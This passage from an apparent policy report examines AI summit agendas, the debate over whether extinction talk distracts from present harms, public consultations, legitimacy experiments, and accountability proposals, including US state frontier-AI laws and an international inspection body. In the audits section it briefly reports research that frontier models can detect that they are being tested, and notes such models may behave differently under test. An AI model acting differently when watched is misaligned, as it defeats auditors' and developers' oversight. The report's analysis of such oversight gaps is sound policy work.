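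The two kinds of risk can also worsen each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present effects on politics and society could worsen other global dangers. For example, a government that has lost public trust because of AI-made falsehoods would find it harder to manage a pandemic. MAP-AI's open letter *Centering human rights in AI governance* (October 2026) takes a similar position. Its 80 endorsers welcomed the growing attention to AI's risks, including warnings from company leaders, and asked that these warnings reinforce attention to long-documented harms "rather than displace" it.

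### Whether talk of extinction distracts

The fear that talk of existential risk displaces attention from present harms is the most testable part of the dispute. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this distraction argument from newspapers and blogs. In this version, attention shifts because talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

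Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for most of this argument. ChatGPT's success explains the surge in investment better than warnings about extinction do, and executives dominated policy debates in other industries without any such warnings. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since work on cleaning biased training data might do little against an extinction risk. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the examples.

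Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in content. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. If extinction talk distracts, people who had read about extinction should have rated present harms lower than the control group did.

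The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings of present harms. The adjusted P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

| Study | Participants | Rating of present harms | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
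| 1, February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| 2, May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | | Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 3, June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | | Capability (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| | | Likelihood (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| | | Impact if they occur (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

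One of the seven results, the fall in perceived impact in the second study, points towards distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. As intended, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group of the third study, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

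The safer conclusion from these experiments is that reading about extinction did not consistently make people care less about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes too far in calling the findings "rather definitive" and saying that extinction headlines clearly increased concern about immediate risks. Only the first study shows a clear increase. The experiments measured reactions to five headlines, which may differ from the effect of years of news coverage. They also included only Americans and Britons, so they cannot show how Kenyans or Indians would respond.

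Attention to some AI harms can crowd others off a summit's agenda without reducing public concern about them. A person can worry about two things at once, but a summit has limited time, and a ministry has limited staff to prepare for it. At Bletchley, four of the first day's roundtables dealt with risk. Three covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control, while the fourth covered bias, elections, crime, online safety and global inequality together. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction of individuals, but treats the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention as an open question.

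Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had previously supported the distraction argument, thinks it is also wrong about policy. In remarks quoted in the LessWrong post, he distinguished the worry about individual opinions from the worry about coalitions that lobby governments, and said the evidence had supported neither. He argued that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. The order was long enough to cover both dangerous capabilities and discrimination, but a day of roundtables does not have room for both.

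Swoboda and colleagues defend the Bletchley agenda by comparing it with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave local air pollution to others. The comparison works for a welfare system that one government runs within its own borders, but not for data labelling, where a client in California can pay a contractor to employ someone in Nairobi. No single government can regulate that whole chain, so data labelling belongs in an international forum at least as much as many safety topics do.

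Campaigners on catastrophic risk also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern about AI rises when messages focus on nearby harms, such as job losses and damage to mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure.

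### From safety to action to impact

The summit series provides a rough test of whether talk of extinction pushed present harms off the agenda. If it did, those harms should have received more attention as that talk faded.

The summits' focus on safety faded quickly after Bletchley. Seoul kept safety and added innovation and inclusivity, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026). France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and India called its own the AI Impact Summit. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the Paris statement a week early and found that it barely mentioned AI's risks.

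Present harms did not replace catastrophic risk as the summits' focus. The Bletchley Declaration was concerned with catastrophe but also called for attention to human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. The Paris statement still referred to human rights and linguistic diversity. The New Delhi declaration, in the copy published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not use the words "risk", "harm", "bias" or "human rights". It recognises AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources and recommends more efficient systems. It mentions training for workers but does not mention data labellers' working conditions, wrongful decisions or languages.

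The declarations therefore came to emphasize growth and access over both kinds of risk. Three declarations are too few to prove why, and the hosts had other reasons to cut sensitive language, including American objections to the Paris text. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction was the main obstacle to discussing present harms. Companies' use of safety language to resist binding rules is a separate problem that can continue whatever a summit's theme.

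The discussions in New Delhi were broader than the declaration. Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) disputes the criticism that safety had disappeared and reports that people talked about language, culture, bias, online safety, inclusion and jobs. This is consistent with Gupta's analysis of the plenary titles, because a topic can be widely discussed in side sessions without being featured in a plenary.

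In *Beyond Impact Lingo*, published by AI Now after the summit, Deshmukh and Samdub (2026) still prefer the new vocabulary of "impact". They write that it at least puts people's needs at the centre, "though weakly", whereas existential risk centres on "the delusions of billionaires". That dismissal ignores the scientists who share the concern and have no company to promote. Their criticism of the summit's results is stronger. They found the commitments from both governments and industry vague and focused on getting more people to use AI.

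Many governments in the Global Majority want wider AI adoption, as the submissions to the UN Dialogue suggested. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reports that analysts consider wider adoption, and managing its consequences, a more immediate concern for India than an existential threat. These governments see being left without AI as a harm in itself, and the language figures give that view some support. But a government that wants its ministries to adopt AI quickly has little reason to publicise cases where its own systems have failed people. The New Delhi summit's declaration did not mention the people shut out of welfare in Telangana, even though India hosted the summit and wrote its agenda.

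## Whether participation changes decisions and public acceptance

Critics who want data workers, welfare claimants and trade unionists at AI summits usually expect governments to make different decisions after hearing from these people, and the public to accept those decisions more readily. Either effect can happen without the other. A ministry may correct a clause because of a letter the public never hears about, or it may hold a popular town hall and then publish the text it had already written.

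The summits offer little evidence on whether participation changes decisions, because hosts rarely publish draft declarations or what each guest asked for. In 2023 Tallberg and colleagues wrote that there was little systematic knowledge of which interests shaped global AI rules. National governments provide better evidence, since some publish the comments they receive on AI policy as well as the final text.

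### Three national consultations

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations in Australia, the United States and Colombia. They sorted commenters by how they described themselves, checked how widely each government publicised its request for comments, and looked for evidence that it used them.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
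| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Comments | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published comments) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |
| Government's next document | Interim response, January 2024 | Report, July 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 |

That is roughly one comment per million people in the United States, one per 700,000 in Colombia and one per 50,000 in Australia. The Australian government also held 12 meetings, with about 550 participants in total. The royal commission on Robodebt, the unlawful welfare debt scheme, reported while the consultation was open, which may have encouraged people to respond.

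The other two governments made commenting harder. The American request contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few of them. The Colombian ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and left it out of the announcement. One commenter complained that it was hard to find.

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed and said that citizens' comments had improved the text, but Aaronson and Moreno found the same structure and content as in the draft, with no changes marked. The ministry told them that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones. A team could have read the 73 forms in six days, but outsiders cannot tell which ones influenced the roadmap. In the United States, an official said that the agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say what they were, and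 according to Aaronson and Moreno, the agency's report did not show how the comments had influenced it.

The Australian government did better. Its interim response summarised the comments and linked them to planned measures, including a temporary expert group that advised on AI safeguards until September 2024. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was responsive, and they rate all three the same on a scale from informing the public to letting it decide. This seems harsh on Australia, though an advisory group is a much smaller concession than a new rule.

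The study measures what governments documented, which may differ from what influenced them. Officials may quietly drop a bad idea after reading a comment, or credit the public with a measure they had already planned.

### The evidence in public comments

Companies could also influence regulators by supplying most of the technical information that regulators read. Legal scholars call this information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it in the 13,698 comments that ten US federal agencies received in response to 40 requests for comment on AI. The researchers removed short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. On a hand-labelled sample, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their format.

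The table shows how many sources each group cited compared with businesses, for comments of the same length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times |
| Civil society | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. These results are evidence against the simplest version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with studies, but they don't show that companies lack influence. A company can describe how its own system behaves without citing anything, and that may be the most useful information a regulator receives. Companies can also leave the formal argument to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses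 did. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that American businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields.

In one part of the analysis, just over half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. A group of 38 commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and ten businesses, made 55% of these citations. This suggests that regulators should check who produced a source, regardless of who submits it.

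The "honest brokers" of the title are commenters who widen the range of options before a regulator, while advocates argue for one. Tran and colleagues put civil society in the first group because it cited every kind of source more often than businesses did. But a campaign group can cite 50 sources that all support its own position. The researchers acknowledge that their data do not record which policies a comment favoured, so the data cannot establish that civil society groups acted as honest brokers.

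They also could not measure whether the citations affected regulators, partly because many of the requests had not yet led to a rule. The best available figure comes from outside AI, in a 2026 study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, which Tran and colleagues cite. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had made no related change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups, and Love argues that they did this to protect the rule in court. The changes in the remaining third suggest commenting sometimes works, although agencies may have had other reasons for making them.

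American agencies must consider the comments they receive before they issue a final rule. A summit host has no such duty, so comments probably change summit declarations less often than they change American rules.

### Experiments on who takes part

Research on public acceptance relies mostly on survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of an institution, then compare how they rate it. Because assignment is random, a large enough difference in ratings can be attributed to the descriptions.

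The experiment closest to the dispute over company influence concerns national parliaments. In *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, Rasmussen and Reher (2022) surveyed about 9,350 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. Participants read about a parliament debating tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars or limits on sugar in drinks. The researchers varied which groups, including environmental or consumer organisations ("cause groups"), the parliament had invited to give evidence, what it decided, and whether the groups and the public agreed with the decision. Participants then rated the process on a five-point scale, based on three statements about whether it was fair, democratic and attentive to all relevant views.

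| Whom the parliament invited | Rating compared with equal numbers of both |
|---|---|
| More cause groups than businesses | −0.33 points |
| More businesses than cause groups | −0.49 points |
| Neither | Almost −1 point |

People therefore disliked a hearing dominated by business, but they disliked a hearing with no outside groups about twice as much. This gives some support to hosts who argue that a summit full of companies is better than a meeting of officials alone. But the business-dominated hearing still included critics. In an experiment on EU agencies that Rasmussen and Reher review, people rated a process that consulted only businesses no higher than one that consulted nobody. In another, on climate negotiations, adding only businesses lowered the rating. A programme like Dublin's, with one trade unionist among the outside speakers, falls between a business-dominated hearing that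 includes critics and a process that consults only businesses.

A favourable decision did not generally make up for an unbalanced hearing. When parliament heard mostly from businesses but adopted the policy that cause groups wanted, people still rated the process lower. This fits poorly with Vivien Schmidt's view that good results can partly compensate for weak participation, though the experiment tested whose preferred policy was adopted, not whether it solved a problem. One of the three statements, about whether policymakers had considered all relevant views, nearly repeats the information about invitations. Rasmussen and Reher found similar results for each statement on its own, so that overlap does not explain the whole effect.

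Experiments on global institutions have less consistent results. *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer, 2013) summarises three online experiments on the UN climate talks. In the first, most participants chose a fairly even mix of officials and civil society for a five-person national delegation. In the second, one group saw a delegation of officials, and another saw the same delegation with an environmental campaigner, a scientist and a business representative added. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for transparency, representation and likely effectiveness.

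In the third experiment, ratings fell sharply when participants learned that civil society would lose its places in the delegation from the following year, and rose substantially when they learned that it would gain them. Gampfer gives no exact figures. One explanation is that people who see a single delegation have nothing to compare it with, while an announced change draws their attention to who is missing. Participants may also have guessed from the announcement what answer the researchers expected. If the pattern holds for AI, a host that excludes groups an earlier host admitted could lose more public support than one that never invited them.

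Jonas Tallberg and Lisa Dellmuth, political scientists at Stockholm University, have tested how the influence of powerful states affects public confidence in international organisations. *Communication about Authority and Purpose* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) reports an experiment from May 2019 in which about 2,000 people in each of the United States and Germany compared pairs of invented organisations. The organisations differed in their purpose, power, openness, decision-making and results, and participants rated their confidence in each organisation from 1 to 9. The table shows the average effect of three differences on these ratings among participants who passed an attention check.

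| Change in the description | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| From only powerful countries having a say to citizens having a say | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| From confidential to public information about decisions | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| From solving few important problems to solving most | +0.29 | +0.39 |

The largest of these effects is about 8% of the scale from no confidence to complete confidence, but the effects can add up. In the United States, Dellmuth and Tallberg predicted an average rating of about 4.3 for an organisation with the least popular features and about 6 for one with the most popular.

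Participation had a larger effect than problem-solving, which seems to favour critics of small clubs, though the comparison depends on how the options were worded. "Only the powerful countries have a say" is about the least attractive way to describe an organisation, and "citizens have a say" implies much more than a seat for a few campaign groups. None of the options included a say for companies.

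*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019), an earlier study, found a different order. It surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in 2016. Some read one favourable sentence about how the UN or the International Monetary Fund worked, and a control group read none. On a scale from 0 to 10, confidence rose by 0.43 points when people read about public meetings, by 0.37 for effective problem-solving and by 0.26 for equal say in decisions. In a separate analysis of UN climate policy, none of the sentences had a statistically significant effect.

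None of these experiments tested an AI summit or other AI forum. The 2019 study's results differed between climate and other subjects, which is a good reason not to assume that the experiments' findings apply to AI. The experiments also surveyed ordinary citizens, many of whom have probably never heard of the Bletchley Declaration, rather than the governments and companies that would have to carry out a summit's promises.

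Why a group is included may affect public acceptance as much as whether it is included. In *The role of nonstate actors for the legitimacy of global governance institutions*, Verhaegen, Ecker-Ehrhardt and Quack expect people's support to depend on what they think a group will contribute, such as expertise, representation or attention to the public interest. They designed experiments in the United States, South Africa, Brazil and Germany to test this. If they are right, people might welcome an AI developer at a session on testing models but object to the same company at a session on workers' rights.

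### Whom people trust to make AI rules

Opinion polls on AI suggest that people distinguish between expertise and trust. Aaronson and Moreno cite a 2023 University of Toronto survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries. Respondents preferred that the companies developing AI regulate it, but only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. These answers would be consistent if people want the companies to do the technical work and somebody else to check it, as they may. Respondents may also have understood the two questions differently, so neither answer alone is good evidence of what the public wants.

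A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries found that, in the median country, 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. An agreement needs both the United States and China to cover most of the leading developers, but their participation may do little to make it popular.

### Whom participants represent

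People who respond to a consultation are seldom typical of the public. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Democratising AI* that participants in open processes have generally selected themselves, which gives their conclusions only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. Individuals wrote three-quarters of the 326 comments in the American consultation, but many of them already had a stake in whether companies should release their models openly, and the anonymous commenters strongly favoured open release. Treated as a poll, the comments would mostly reflect the views of enthusiasts.

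Inviting participants doesn't solve this problem, because the host then chooses them. Seger and colleagues prefer choosing a representative group by lot and giving its members time and access to experts, as citizens' assemblies do.

Another reply is that participants can be useful without representing anyone. A Kenyan data labeller can describe a contract that prevents workers from reporting abuse, and a single accurate account may be enough to expose a flaw in a proposed rule. This is a good reason to hear from affected people, but it gives them no special right to decide the final text. Some organisations, such as trade unions, have a stronger claim because they can show that their members elect their leaders. Campaign groups that depend on foundations usually can't show this.

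The objection also applies to companies, since a developer that volunteers for a working group is as self-selected as any campaigner. Companies can still claim a place because of what they know, but so can other people with relevant knowledge.

Consultations used mainly to gather expertise tend to favour organisations. Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals, because earlier research suggested that such comments rarely contain much evidence. This was reasonable in a study of citations, but regulators may read comments in a similar way, since a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency found that they valued data and technical recommendations. Companies can pay for a 30-page submission of this kind, which puts them at an advantage over someone who has lost a benefit because of an algorithm and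 may have only a short letter to offer.

### Consultation after the decision

Governments can also consult people to win approval for something they have already decided, and the experiments suggest that this could work. In Rasmussen and Reher's study, people gave the highest ratings when both sides got what they wanted, but inviting both sides raised ratings on average across all the decisions parliament might have made, including those that went against the groups it had heard. A host could therefore gain perceived legitimacy from a consultation that had no effect on the text and did not improve the forum's normative legitimacy.

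However, an unchanged text is weak evidence of bad faith. Commenters often contradict each other, and officials who hear equally good arguments for a stricter and a looser rule may sensibly keep the one they have. A consultation can also be worthwhile when the government rejects every suggestion, if it explains why. Seger and colleagues describe legitimacy as acceptance that a decision was fair and well considered, which people can grant even when they disagree with the decision. American agencies have a strong reason to answer serious objections in writing because they have to defend their rules in court, but summit hosts face no such pressure.

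Participants can withhold their approval by publicly criticising the process, as 12 civil society guests did after Bletchley. This is easier for a well-known institute than for a small group that needs the host's goodwill to be invited again. Some groups may reasonably accept a token place, hoping for a better one later, and Gampfer's third experiment suggests that taking that place away would hurt the host.

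A government that invites people only for show may also gain less approval than the experiments predict, because people who follow real consultations often doubt what they are told, while participants in an experiment have no reason to doubt the description they read. According to OECD figures that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32% of people in member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

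## Proposals for holding companies and forums to account

Summit hosts can ignore the people they consult because nobody can make them explain why, and companies can break summit promises for much the same reason. Reformers have proposed rules for the forums, their attendees and the companies that develop AI. Some also want new bodies, such as an international inspectorate or citizens' assemblies.

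Mark Bovens's three elements of accountability (information, debate and consequences) allow a comparison of these ideas. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, turned them into a four-point scale:

- **Strong:** All three elements work, an independent body hears the case, and it has a record of enforcement.
- **Adequate:** All three elements are present, with limited gaps.
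- **Strained:** At least one element is badly impaired, for instance because the information comes only from the company.
- **Failing:** At least one element is missing.

Rost rated six existing arrangements: nuclear inspections and the US regulation of AI medical devices as strong, the UK's AI Safety Institute as adequate, the EU's AI Act and American courts' use of sentencing algorithms as strained, and companies' voluntary commitments as failing. One person made all the judgements, and some are debatable. The UK institute publishes its evaluations and answers to Parliament, but AI companies do not have to answer to it, and it cannot demand access to a model or block its release. Bovens would also count bad publicity as a consequence, so a more lenient analyst might call voluntary commitments strained.

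The table applies the scale to the main proposals. None can earn "strong" yet, because that rating requires a record of enforcement.

| Proposal | Information | Debate | Consequences | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of summit promises | Good, if someone independent checks the entries | Regular reviews | Publicity, loss of a place at the summit | Strained |
| Disclosure of participants' interests | Good | None | Few | Failing |
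| Tobacco-style limits on industry contact | Published records of meetings | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Strained |
| California and New York laws | Mostly companies' own reports | State officials and courts | Fines | Strained |
| Illinois law, once audits begin | Outside auditors as well | State officials and courts | State enforcement | Adequate |
| International inspection body | Inspectors' own findings | A board of member states | Loss of access to advanced chips | Adequate, if states accept it |
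| Citizens' assembly | Evidence from witnesses | Citizens question the witnesses | None | Failing |

### Rules for the forums

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) and the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) published the most detailed list of summit reforms, *From Delhi to Geneva*, just after the New Delhi summit. It contains ten recommendations, although Hickok and colleagues, who work for the two organisations, count nine. Most concern participation, such as holding consultations at conferences that people in the Global Majority already attend. Those most relevant to accountability would have hosts review old commitments before announcing new ones, publish the submissions they receive, and explain how these affected the outcome and how hosts are chosen.

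The choice of hosts is unclear. In February 2026 the United Arab Emirates was due to host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*. Three months later, Swiss officials told a workshop that the Emirates and Japan had both expressed interest in hosting future summits. A group that wanted to influence the 2028 agenda could not be sure which government to approach.

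Velasco and colleagues propose that the inner group of countries choose each host two years ahead. The previous, current and next hosts would work together on the agenda, an arrangement diplomats call a troika. This would give outside groups more time to prepare.

A permanent secretariat could keep records and follow up on promises after a host's turn ends. Velasco and colleagues compare three versions: the host runs everything with a small working group, a small permanent team assists each host, or an independent office serves the whole series. An independent office would be best at tracking promises, but whoever housed it might gain influence over it. Housing it at the OECD, for example, could put off China, which is not a member. Velasco and colleagues recommend the small permanent team, which would leave each host free to shape its own summit.

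Belfield (2024) suggested in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a secretariat could also check whether companies were keeping their safety commitments. This would require more independence than organizing meetings, because officials on loan from a government that is seeking a developer's investment may hesitate to announce that the developer broke its commitments.

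In May 2026, the Global Network Initiative (GNI), CCG and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications held an online workshop with more than 65 participants from five regions. GNI's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports broad support for a public register listing each summit promise with a named owner and a deadline. Reviews would take place between summits, and an independent monitor would track progress. The Asian group suggested requiring an owner and a review process for any commitment when organisers propose a session.

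Participants discussed several models. One was the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records, with traffic-light colours to show progress. Another was the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, whose member countries publish what oil, gas and mining companies pay them. The initiative can suspend a country, a sanction that AI summits lack, but its power is limited because countries can leave. Azerbaijan's government left in March 2017, the day after the initiative suspended the country over its treatment of civil society.

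The ten recommendations do not include publishing lists of participants, although this would be one of the easiest reforms. The British government published lists for Bletchley and Seoul, but the Irish government did not publish one for Dublin. Lists would need to omit people whose own governments might punish them for attending, but that does not justify withholding the names of companies.

The Swiss government has been more open to these ideas than a host has to be. At the first UN Dialogue in July 2026, its environment minister, Albert Rösti, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, as Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported. In April, two Swiss ambassadors had helped moderate a roundtable on the Geneva summit. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) combines the roundtable's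 findings with those of an online consultation. The roundtable was by invitation only, but the consultation drew 55 submissions, 52 of them substantive, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. The government set the summit's direction four months later. It could meet one of the ten recommendations by publishing a note explaining which suggestions it accepted or rejected and why.

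In a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue, CCG and GNI (2026) similarly asked it to develop concrete commitments for both states and companies, with mechanisms to hold both to them. This would be harder in the Dialogue than at a summit, because any government that disliked a mechanism could oppose it.

### Rules for participants

Participants at the May workshop asked most often for money. They wanted hosts to pay for civil society groups' travel and help with their visas, and those from the Global Majority called this a prerequisite for taking part. This support would not cost much compared with the summit. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the federal budget for the summit at nearly 6 million francs, and five per cent of that would give 100 people about 3,000 francs each.

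A group that needs company money to attend a summit has a reason to avoid criticising its sponsors there. Google and Amazon helped to sponsor the GNI and CCG event in New Delhi, though nothing suggests that they shaped its programme. A common fund would reduce the pressure on such groups if donors could not choose who received the grants.

The host could also require participants to declare their employer, main funders and financial interests, and publish the declarations beside their names. The rule should apply to companies and also to campaigners and academics, many of whom depend on foundations or corporate grants. Disclosure would help an audience judge what it hears, but it provides only the first of Bovens's three elements, because a company can declare an interest in a text and then help to write it.

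Some critics want limits like those on the tobacco industry. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco control convention, adopted in 2003, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines that the member states agreed in 2008 explain how:

- Officials meet the industry only when they need to in order to regulate it, and they do so in public where possible.
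- Governments refuse partnerships with tobacco companies and do not accept voluntary codes in place of law.
- People with interests in the industry do not work on tobacco policy.
- Companies have to give governments accurate information about their products and activities.

A government that followed these rules could not have let Meta's chief executive draft the White House accord or accepted the Seoul commitments as a substitute for legislation. It would also have struggled to justify a summit at which business held most of the speaking slots.

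One objection is that AI companies know things that regulators need. Tobacco regulators can buy a packet of cigarettes and test it, but an AI regulator cannot learn how a developer trained an unreleased model without the developer's help. The tobacco rules partly address this, because they restrict lobbying and partnerships while requiring companies to hand over information. AI regulators can likewise require a company's engineers to answer questions about a model without inviting its executives to negotiate the rules.

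A more serious objection is that the reason for the tobacco rules applies less well to AI. The guidelines rest on a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health, since cigarettes kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them. AI products help many of their users, and developers sometimes want the same safeguards as the public, so a general presumption against contact is hard to defend.

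Governments could still adopt the narrower rules. They could publish records of their meetings with developers about a planned text, let only officials or independent experts draft it, and stop staff from working on rules that would apply to a company they had recently left. Under these limits, a developer could explain why a proposed test would not work, and its critics could see the explanation in time to reply.

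### Laws for companies

Summits cannot fine companies, so proposals for holding companies to account usually depend on national or state law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for large developers of frontier AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares the three laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audits in the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

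| Law | Takes effect | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 15 days, whistleblower protection |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, registration of large developers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |

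These laws improve on the Seoul commitments mainly by giving officials the right to make demands of developers. A developer that misses a deadline under SB 53 has broken the law, and the state's attorney general can take it to court. The incident reports also create a record outside the company. But officials still get most of their information from the company itself. As Rost points out, SB 53 also does not let the state stop a company from releasing a model.

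The definition of an incident is also narrow. California's law covers catastrophes, and theft or loss of control that causes death or injury, so a developer would not have to report that its model wrongly denied thousands of people a benefit. The three laws therefore do little about most of the present harms that critics of the summits describe.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company does not disclose. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team may have to rely on general employment law, and a contractor's employee in Nairobi is even less likely to be protected.

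An audit could provide information without relying on the company's honesty or an employee's courage, but its reliability depends heavily on who picks and pays the auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million for other work, so it had a strong financial incentive to please Enron. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audited and created a board to inspect auditors. AI auditing has no such board. Illinois would gain more from its audits if officials could read them in full and disqualify a careless auditor.

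Even an honest auditor might miss a dangerous ability in a model. Rost cites research in which frontier models detected with up to 80% accuracy that they were being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results can mislead both the auditor and the developer. Tests also cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, though they can show that it has one. An auditor can give much firmer answers about a company's procedures, such as whether staff ran the promised tests and whether managers acted on the results.

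Fines are the weakest part of the American laws. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so the fine is always less than 0.2% of revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is 0.002%. The EU could fine the same developer up to 3%, or $1.5 billion. A lawsuit seeking the American fines may still have some effect, because it also brings bad publicity and can force a company to hand over documents.

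The US Food and Drug Administration has stronger powers over medical devices, including those that use AI. It reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, collects reports of harm and can order recalls. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, most of them narrow systems for reading scans. A manufacturer may also agree with the agency in advance on how it will update a device, and any change outside the plan requires a new review.

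Rost suggests a similar approach for frontier AI. A developer would fix its risk thresholds and test methods in advance, and would have to go to a regulator before changing them. This would make it harder for companies to weaken their frameworks without a clear explanation, which SaferAI's researchers found some had done. But the approach would suit products that change slowly better than frontier models. When Rost wrote, the agency had not authorised any device based on generative AI, and a regulator that took months to approve each new test method could leave developers using outdated ones.

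### An international inspection body

State and national laws give one country no assurance about what happens in another. Belfield proposed an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would set safety standards, monitor whether companies and states followed them, and help poorer countries benefit from AI. Belfield expected it to grow in stages from the work of national safety institutes and the AI summits, and trial inspections of data centres would come last.

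The plan also includes a penalty. Under a separate treaty, countries could not import the most advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Belfield thought this could work because a frontier training run needs huge numbers of these chips and only a few companies make them. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on the five to ten largest developers.

Belfield argues that although a finished AI model may be intangible, making one requires expensive chips, buildings and electricity. This is a reply to critics who have said that AI is intangible software and nothing like uranium. One proposed check would send coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run.

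This works for detecting secret training runs, but not for judging the resulting models. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium. AI inspectors could count chips, but as Rost argues, they have no comparable way to measure what a model can do. An agency might confirm that a company had trained a model in a declared data centre but not know whether the model was safe. Belfield's plan would also work less well if developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

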